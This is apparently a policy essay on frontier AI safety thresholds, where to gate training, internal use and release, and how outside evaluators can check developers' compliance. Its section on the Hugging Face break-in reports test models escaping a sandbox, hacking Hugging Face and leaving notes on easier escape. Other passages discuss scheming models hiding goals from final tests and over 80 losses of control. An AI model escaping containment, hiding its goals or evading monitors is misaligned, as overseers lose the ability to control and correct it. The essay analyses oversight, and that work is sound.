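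Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The condition for passing a limit would also need its own test. Experts could agree that a model had reached 0.70 but disagree about whether its developer could monitor it. Perplexity therefore seems best suited to triggering a review, or a pause until a review is complete. Developers would still need to test models that stay under the limit for specific dangers.

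### What to settle before the test

Larch could avoid most of the arguments over its break-in test by publishing a more complete rule. The rule would have to identify the checkpoint and specify the networks, tools, instructions and computing allowance. It would also have to cover how Larch will treat repeated runs, cheating and spoiled runs, and how much uncertainty Larch will accept. An outside tester could keep the details of the networks secret until the test so that Larch couldn't train the model on them.

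The rule also needs a procedure for evidence that conflicts with the test result. If the model scores four out of twenty but breaks into a real company's network during development, Larch shouldn't be able to launch it just because the score was low. Larch could let an outside assessor use their judgement to block the launch on other evidence, with written reasons, but let no one use such evidence to excuse a failed test.

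Outsiders might apply even a published rule inconsistently. One way to check is to give the same checkpoints to two teams that don't communicate and ask each which models crossed the threshold. Most of the models should be close to the threshold, because teams would agree too easily on clearly harmless ones, and a few should have known abilities that their developer has trained them to hide. With ten models, two teams that guessed by tossing coins would agree on all of them only about once in a thousand trials.

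A reviewer who only reads the developer's argument can't provide this evidence. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February case on the risk from automated research assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. In the autumn, METR worked from much of the underlying data, which is closer to an independent verdict. A stronger test would have both teams run the measurements themselves and commit to their answers before seeing the developer's. If they disagreed about a model, the rule could treat it as over the threshold until a third team had tested it.

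## Should the threshold block release, internal use or training?

Larch's threshold applies on 1 March, the day it plans to launch its model. By then it will have finished training the model, and its engineers may have spent weeks using it to write software. An AI model can harm people outside the company while its developer is still training or testing it. Waiting until launch day makes more sense for products like drugs and aircraft, which do most of their harm after launch.

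### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, according to the newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. It had switched off many of the models' usual safeguards and relied on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to contain them. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test. One of them left notes on how future AI systems could escape more easily, according to *The canary in the AI coal mine* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times.

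A rule that blocked only releases would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test. The rule could also lead to more accidents like it, since developers have to test dangerous abilities with the safeguards off to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. A capability test couldn't have shown whether it was safe to proceed either, because the test was the dangerous step. Before starting the test, OpenAI needed good evidence that the sandbox would hold.

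The break-in is weaker evidence about everyday internal use. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and employees doing ordinary work would have less reason to turn them off. But internal use may have fewer safeguards to begin with. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, companies have often not deployed internal safeguards. And the OpenAI model that gained limited internet access on 20 September was doing a training task.

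### Why release is the usual place for a gate

Misuse by the public begins at release. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. A developer with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, but a product with 100 million users would have about 100 such users. The developer can also monitor its employees much more closely than its customers.

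Release is the easiest step to observe. Customers and journalists can see when a company starts selling a model, but usually can't see when its staff start using it. A developer makes only a few major releases a year, while it may produce hundreds of checkpoints. A threshold that blocks only release also lets the company keep studying a dangerous model, which it may need to do to build safeguards.

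METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which favors earlier gates, agrees that testing before deployment can prevent many harms but objects to treating a model as completely safe until then. Even before deployment, staff could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, or someone could steal the weights.

A decision at release comes too late to guard against theft. A thief who copies the weights can use the model before its release and remove the safeguards, so the developer needs good enough security before it trains a model worth stealing. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and test for dangerous abilities earlier.

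### What the final checkpoint can hide

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model may miss scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model could pass the final tests if it avoided obvious misbehaviour while its developers were watching, and if testers couldn't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Earlier in training, the same model might have been worse at hiding its goals.

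Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the whole training run. They would test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and the rewards the model received, and review how the developer responded to each problem it noticed.

That last record matters because a developer can hide a problem while trying to fix it. Suppose Larch notices its model planning to cheat and trains it on examples of more honest-looking reasoning. The plans disappear from the model's written reasoning, but Larch can't easily tell whether the model has stopped planning to cheat or has only stopped writing it down. If each such fix independently has a 10% chance of merely hiding the problem, ten fixes have a 65% chance of hiding at least one problem. A reviewer who saw only the final model would not know that Larch had made any of these fixes.

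Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, so nobody knows how best to test for one. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it stands to gain from demand for them. Developers could partly answer whether detection is easier during training, with fairly little effort, by running Apollo's tests on old checkpoints.

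These assessments can take place while training continues, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases, and it suggests keeping the early ones separate from the release schedule. This should make developers more willing to take part, but the assessments can't serve as a gate unless they can cause a delay. Larch would also have to agree in advance which findings would stop the training run.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing whenever the risk may have risen meaningfully, such as when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a developer gives a released model a new tool such as web search. A threshold checked only at release would miss both cases.

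### Three stages and three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's reviews before research, internal deployment and external deployment must address different dangers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Since the July break-in, it has cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and put several layers of isolation around them, according to IT Home.

Much of that protection goes away when a model enters internal deployment. Employees can then give the model access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore depends more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. At external deployment, OpenAI also has to stop customers from misusing the model.

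A single threshold for training, internal use and release would work badly. A model that is good at writing cyberattacks may be acceptable in a secure sandbox but not for public release. A model that tries to evade its monitors shouldn't have access to the company's code, even if it would be no help to a terrorist. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already distinguishes between stages. It requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

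On 28 September 2026, eight days after the escape during training, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

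A threshold during training is useful because a developer can stop a run before the model learns anything more. But the model keeps changing, so a sound safety argument may be out of date within days. Larch's safety case would need to specify which abilities it covers, and the run would have to stop if a checkpoint went beyond them. The shared perplexity limit that Altman and Brockman want could trigger such a stop during pretraining, but it would be less useful during reinforcement learning.

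OpenAI says its safety cases will slow releases but make it more confident in them, according to IT Home. That is a reasonable trade. But for now, OpenAI's leaders decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### Counting days

A developer can also wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic's wait is 14 days from the end of training, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety work is exempt. Amodei thinks even a short delay is useful because it stops a new model from being used immediately to build its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

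A fixed wait slows a developer proportionally more when it can build each new model faster with the help of the last. If Larch needs 120 days to build a model, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to that time, and a 90-day wait adds at most 75%. If better AI cuts the work to 30 days, the same waits add at most 47% and 300%. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models can keep working during the wait.

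Outsiders can check a count of days if they know when it started, but counting from the end of training leaves some room for argument. Larch could declare training finished on 1 February, keep making "small improvements" until 14 February, and start using the model a day later. Anna Wang proposed in November 2026 that the clock should start when the developer gives an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Further training would change the file and its hash, so Larch would have to submit a new hash and restart the wait. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that nobody was using the model during the wait.

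A developer can complete a required waiting period without anyone testing the model. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an automatic updater that now waits at least three days before proposing most new versions of outside software. A review of 21 attacks found that people usually caught malicious versions within hours, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026). The delay gives people time to examine a version before it spreads further, but it does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Larch will learn nothing more about its model during the 14-day wait if nobody examines it.

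Fourteen days is also a short time to examine a frontier model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* notes that the EU's code of practice describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is twice Anthropic's wait. In 2025 METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a similar evaluation and a second look at anything worrying.

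A rule that waits for evidence has the opposite strengths. Larch could use its model as soon as reviewers were satisfied that it wouldn't sabotage research, which might take a few days or never happen. This gives Larch a reason to test the model well. But an outsider has to trust the reviewers' judgement, and a reviewer under pressure could approve the model on the first day.

A law could require both a wait of at least 60 days and the reviewers' approval. Larch then couldn't start using the model early by rushing the reviewers, or start without their approval once the 60 days were up. Harmless models would have to wait too. That may be acceptable for the few models that significantly advance the frontier, but it would be a poor rule for every checkpoint.

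### The gap between internal and public models

Some critics think delaying public release can make matters worse. Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart from METR's report on Anthropic to compare the company's best public model with the best one most of its employees could use. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model led by an average of about 5 points on the report's index of benchmark scores. Including the weeks when Fable was off the market raises the average to 5.4 points. The estimate may understate Anthropic's lead over the public, because a smaller group of employees could have had a better model earlier.

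The gap grows with both the delay and the speed of progress:

gap in points ≈ points gained per year × release delay in years

Suppose a developer's models gain 20 points a year and reach the public three months after its staff get them. The public models are then 5 points behind the internal ones. Delaying releases by another three months would double that gap to 10 points if internal progress continued at the same speed. The gap would also double if progress became twice as fast, even with no extra delay.

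Brinton argues that the gap between developers' internal and public models keeps the public from seeing what AI can do and makes the race between developers worse. He would bar developers from using unreleased models for their own research. A developer that held back a dangerous model could then not use it to build the next one, and would lose much of the advantage of keeping it secret.

In a related argument about loss of control, *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. A misaligned model that does most of the work of building its successor may pass on its goals. By the time the successor reaches a release gate, it may be able to fake good behaviour, and its developer may be under great pressure to launch. The author is far from confident, and accepts that delay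 probably reduces misuse in the short term.

Brinton's rule works poorly for a model that is unsafe for the public but fairly safe in the hands of a few trusted engineers, as a model that is very good at finding security flaws might be. The rule would also give a developer eager to use such a model in research a reason to release it too soon. Public release also lets competitors use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. According to the blog post, this is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing early.

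His argument is stronger for models that might sabotage research or escape control. If Larch can't trust a model to follow instructions when a customer uses it, it has little reason to trust the model with the code for its successor. So Larch should have to meet its thresholds for loss of control and automated research before internal use, and its thresholds for public misuse before release. Its protection against theft has to be ready even earlier.

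### What would settle where the gate belongs

Data on the number and severity of incidents at each stage would help decide where the threshold should apply. OpenAI's 80 or so reported losses of control happened during testing, which shows that harm before release isn't a one-off, but the number doesn't show how they compare with misuse after release. If customers caused nearly all serious harm, the extra burden of thresholds before release would be hard to justify. The comparison could never be complete, because the worst outcomes before or after release may not have happened yet.

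A developer could test Apollo's claim by training several models and giving some of them a harmless hidden goal. One team of testers would get only the final checkpoints, and a second team would also get the training records. If the second team found many more of the hidden goals, that would be a strong reason to require checks during training. If both teams did equally well, testing the final checkpoint before internal use might be enough, at least for goals like those in the experiment.

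Brinton's case depends on how much a new internal model speeds up work on the next one. Anthropic could measure this by giving similar research tasks to teams using the old model during a waiting period and to teams using the new model after it ends. If the new model made little difference, waiting before using it for internal research would achieve little and the gap would matter less. But if it sped up the work a lot, a threshold that blocked only release would still let the company do the work that most needs checking.

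Outsiders also have to be able to verify a threshold that blocks internal use or training. Almost anyone can check whether Larch is selling a model, but to show that its engineers have stopped using one, Larch would have to let outsiders inspect its computing logs and access records, and probably interview its staff.

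## Can evaluators inside a company confirm that thresholds were applied?

To confirm that Larch applied its threshold, an outsider has to reconstruct a decision that a few people made in private. Researchers call this a compliance review, an independent outsider's assessment of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Homewood and colleagues, distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out control the risks well enough. Suppose Larch promises to hold back a model only if it breaks into all twenty test networks. If Larch keeps that promise, it passes a compliance review but should fail an adequacy review.

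By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission compliance reviews. Outsiders have since spent months inside the leading developers, but mostly to study how models behave rather than to check whether the developers followed their own rules.

### Reconstructing a launch decision

Suppose Larch launched its model on 1 March and an assessor arrives in April. She needs the framework that was in force on launch day, with the date and author of every change. If Larch raised its limit from ten break-ins to twelve on 28 February, a model with eleven break-ins would exceed the old limit but meet the new one. Larch's website may not help her, because California gives a company 30 days to publish a change.

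She also has to establish that Larch tested the checkpoint it launched. In 2023 the team that later became METR examined GPT-4 before its release. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team wrote that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version and further training done by the team itself. Even an honest, thorough test of an earlier checkpoint may not show whether the company applied its threshold to the product.

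Then she needs the log of every run, including the ones Larch abandoned. Larch's summary would give her only the result, eight break-ins out of twenty. She would need the logs to see that five runs had used up their computing allowance. If she read only some of the logs, she could miss errors. Suppose Larch has 200 logs and its staff recorded five wrongly. If she reads 20 at random, she has a 41% chance of opening at least one of the five. She would have to read 90 for a 95% chance, and she would still have to recognise the mistake.

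The count doesn't show why Larch launched. To find out, she needs the papers the chief executive had that day, the names of everyone who took part, and any objections they raised. If the engineer's warning about the computing allowance reached the chief executive, Larch launched knowing that the true count might be thirteen. If a manager didn't pass the warning on, the procedure failed, but the chief executive may have acted honestly.

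People often know things that nobody wrote down, so she should choose which staff to interview and speak to them in private. Suppose 40 people worked on the test and the launch, and three of them know about the spoiled runs. If she picks eight at random, she has about an even chance of meeting at least one of the three, whereas Larch could pick eight that include none of them.

Last, she compares the decision with what Larch deployed. The launched model may have had weaker safeguards than the decision required, or selected partners may have had access to it since January.

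She may conclude that Larch complied, that it didn't, or that the records are too poor to tell. The framework should treat poor records as a failure, because otherwise a company could hide a violation by keeping no minutes. Vague wording causes a similar problem. If the framework only requires Larch to "consider" the results, she can confirm little more than that it did so.

An assessor's confidence should depend on how easily someone could have fooled her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for this, called AI Assurance Levels. If she has read only Larch's summary, she can say that it is internally consistent. If she has also compared it with the logs, she can say that it is accurate, provided the logs are genuine. To vouch for the logs, she would need evidence that Larch could not have altered.

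### What METR has examined

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to this kind of work. For an October 2025 review, METR (2025) used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A compliance reviewer would need these sources, among others, but METR used them to assess an argument about sabotage by AI models, not a launch decision.

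A review that METR published in May 2026 shows what an outsider can catch. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

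METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a key field, also supported it. The lack of public reports became evidence only after the release, so it couldn't have justified Anthropic's decision to release the model. A compliance reviewer has to separate the evidence a company had when it made a decision from evidence that emerged later, because a decision can turn out well even if the company had too little evidence at the time.

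Anthropic's report also relied heavily on evidence the public can't see, including the company's internal tests, its monitoring for signs of faster research, and the full survey. METR saw only some of this evidence. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the evidence it saw, and trust Anthropic about the rest and about its reasons for keeping any of it private.

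The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which use independent methods. A compliance review is mostly confirmatory, so the assessor doesn't have to repeat the developer's tests, such as by rebuilding twenty simulated networks. But she needs access to the evidence as it stood on the day of the release decision.

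These reviews come too late to hold back a launch. METR published its reviews of two chapters of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, the first at least seven weeks after the report. Such reviews can still expose a breach, but customers may already have been using the model for weeks.

### Four companies and a silent exit

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote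 the public report.

None of the four companies could veto the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response. The assessment covered companies rather than particular models, and METR deliberately didn't tie it to releases. That suits the danger METR was studying, but it means METR didn't examine whether any company had applied a threshold before a launch.

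METR is unusually frank about the concessions it made. Until a company had approved non-public information for the report, it could withdraw without METR announcing it. Companies could also have information removed or anonymized, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

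A company's quiet withdrawal would do more damage in a compliance review. Suppose ten developers agree to a review and three have broken their thresholds. If two of the three withdraw quietly, the public sees eight reports and one breach, a breach rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. METR had good reason to accept the condition for a pilot, since the alternative may have been no pilot. But a company that has promised a compliance review shouldn't be able to cancel it without announcing it.

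### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew roughly what they were looking for, because they began after the harm had happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days on site trying to work out how OpenAI's agents had reasoned and worked together (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

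OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It grew to six days over three trips, and the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. If they had stopped after two days, they would have written their report from incomplete records. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit, but an assessor shouldn't have to depend on an extension. At Larch, a fixed two-day visit might end before anyone noticed that the spoiled runs were missing.

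The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them over six days, and they handed much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Relying on these analyses is a weakness in a study of how agents behave. A compliance reviewer could give AI tools an easier job, such as finding every run of a named test, and check a sample of the results by hand.

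The published report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this worry affected how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

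One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for the restrictions. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require it when an incident is severe enough. This would remove most of the investigators' worry about discouraging companies from letting them in, because companies would have no choice.

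### Two promises and a month of bargaining

An embedded evaluator stays longer than a visiting investigator and can notice a problem before anyone announces it. In September 2026 Amodei said such evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access", and the company said they should have editorial independence.

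On 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic says the description doesn't fit all of its discussions. OpenAI says it asked only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

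The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals, and evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Two remedies under discussion could also do harm. Having company staff watch evaluators at work would make private interviews impossible. Barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time could leave some developers without a good assessor, because so few people are qualified.

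In October METR said that people running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". On 14 October it proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November.

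| Arrangement | Who sets the scope? | Who can be interviewed? | Who can block publication? | Does it check compliance with thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October proposals | METR wants a broad survey of misalignment | Staff, in private | Redactions allowed but disclosed | Not the focus |
| Anthropic and METR | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to talk | No veto; narrow redactions | It could, but nobody has promised a verdict |
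| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Not announced | Anthropic | Not announced |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four agreed claims about subversion | Staff OpenAI selects; others on request | OpenAI can redact and restrict use of interviews | No |
| OpenAI and METR | One agreed training run; METR sets priorities within it | Unclear | OpenAI can redact | No |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's tests of alignment | Researchers OpenAI has approved | No public results on internal-only models | No, but a planned follow-on comes close |
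| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Unclear | OpenAI can redact | No |

### What Anthropic gives METR

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, where it has employee-level access and publication rights similar to those in the middle tier.

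Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR has said its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

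This is probably enough to reconstruct a launch decision. Anthropic has given up any veto over findings about its practices, which clearly include whether it follows its own policy. METR's 11-week study has already helped establish that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for faster AI research. A compliance reviewer would then ask when Anthropic's leaders first had evidence of this, what the policy required of them at that point, and whether they did it.

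Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information stay off limits. A compliance reviewer can do without the first two. Privilege is a bigger problem because it protects confidential communications with lawyers, who often advise on important launches. If Larch labelled its launch papers as legal advice, the assessor could lose the record of who objected and why. Larch could avoid this by having its lawyers write separate notes and leaving the rest of the record open to the assessor.

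### What OpenAI gives its four assessors

OpenAI's agreements cover narrower questions. Six people from Apollo will work at the company for four months, according to Zvi, who quotes the terms. They will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke a model into doing so, whether any model has tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind an attempt. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve training runs.

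Zvi thinks all four are good choices and is glad the work is happening, but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could reply that these questions matter more, because correct launch paperwork is little comfort if a model can hide its intentions from every monitor. That is a good reason to start with alignment, but not to leave out compliance, since a compliance review needs far less new science.

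OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess how the company evaluates and interprets risk. OpenAI could extend these reviews, since an assessor who already knows how it interprets a score could also ask how its leaders acted on it.

Transluce may be able to partly confirm whether OpenAI applied its thresholds. The two plan a follow-on study of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform decisions to release a model. It would be the first of the November arrangements to cover the launch decision. To count as a compliance review, the study would also have to compare those decisions with the framework in force at the time, and Transluce would have to be able to publish the answer. Under its present terms, Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public,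 so it couldn't publish its results on a model that OpenAI had withheld.

#### Approved colleagues and formal statements

Apollo's terms for interviews would make it hard to learn about a breach from an employee. According to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. The engineer who noticed Larch's spoiled runs would therefore have to let the company know that she wanted to talk. OpenAI says assessors can ask to meet people who aren't on the approved list.

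Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI's employees can give its models access to Slack during internal deployment, so some of the models being assessed may have more access to the company's conversations than the assessors do. Messages are important evidence of compliance because people write them at the time, before anyone knows that a decision will be controversial.

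Apollo can't publish what it learns in an interview unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against rumours and honest mistakes. But if Larch's engineer told the assessor that the chief executive knew about the spoiled runs, the assessor couldn't prove it without the messages or the minutes. If Larch wouldn't confirm it either, the public would learn only that Larch had declined to confirm something.

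The redaction terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Disputes over trade secrets should also be easier to settle in a compliance review than in a study of how training shaped a model. A rival would learn almost nothing from a statement such as "The limit was ten, the launched model broke into eleven networks, and the company had that result before it launched." The agreement could list a few facts of this kind that the company may never redact.

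OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is plausible for a pilot, but in September Altman promised employee-like access, which these terms don't provide.

### Who pays, who appoints and who can end it

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and it can't take donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money for salaries. However, METR discloses that developers give it a significant amount of free model use and that a small part of its income comes from the European AI Office.

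An assessor can be financially independent and still need the company's permission to work. METR writes that it depends on strong working relationships with developers, and that this influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions in its four-company report. It also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most careful writers would leave out such claims anyway, but METR gives the working relationships as part of the context for these choices, and a reader can't tell how often they were the deciding factor. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

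Some evidence suggests that METR can criticise Anthropic without losing access. In May it publicly called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only a mild test, because METR agreed with the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic had launched a model in breach of its own policy.

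Personal ties are harder to assess. The people who study these risks know each other, and METR, for example, is indirectly connected to Anthropic through a funder and a family. Barring everyone with a friend at a developer would exclude many of the people who could understand the logs. A better rule would require evaluators to disclose close ties and keep those who have them off the relevant review. It would also bring in someone from another field to examine the decision record, since checking dates, versions and minutes takes an auditor's skills more than an AI researcher's.

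Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's research staff, and Zvi thinks it looks like contract work. The work may be very useful, but Goodfire would be a poor choice to judge OpenAI's launch decisions.

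Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A developer with that power can weaken a review without dismissing anyone, by inviting assessors it expects to be lenient. An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, and some alternatives. For a compliance review, developers could pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the assessor and set the length of the visit. Developers would still have to open their files, but they couldn't pick a lenient assessor.

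#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to Zvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

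The three researchers say the new agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access publicly, and says nobody had a good answer.

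OpenAI may have had a sound reason to dismiss the three researchers for breaking confidentiality rules, and the researchers may also be right about the agreements. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions allowed. Either way, other employees now know that three colleagues who worked with outside investigators lost their jobs over sharing information, and some will say less to the next assessor.

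The law may not reassure staff, because the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover reports to a private assessor. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access, and independent control of findings. A developer could provide much of this protection itself by stating in writing that staff may tell an embedded evaluator anything about a launch decision, and by telling the evaluator about any plan to dismiss someone who has done so.

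### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, since both groups sit inside the company, read its records and talk to its staff. But as the banking scholar Julie Andersen Hill has pointed out, the government chooses the bank examiners and, if they find problems, can order changes or even close the bank. Anthropic chose METR, which can't order the company to do anything.

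The number of evaluators also matters. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six evaluators who also design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He is right about a full audit, but a review of one launch decision is much smaller, and six people with the right records could probably finish it in a few weeks. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as rare and hopes other developers will copy it.

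Publication matters more for METR than for a bank examiner because METR has no legal power. An examiner can stop a bank from doing something dangerous without persuading the public. METR can only tell people what it found and hope that customers, investors, courts or legislators act on it. A redaction that would hardly affect an examiner's work could therefore remove most of METR's influence.

For now, the comparison is more accurate about where METR's evaluators work than about what they can do. Congress could change that by giving evaluators a legal right to the records and giving an agency the power to act on their findings.

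### Trying it on a real launch

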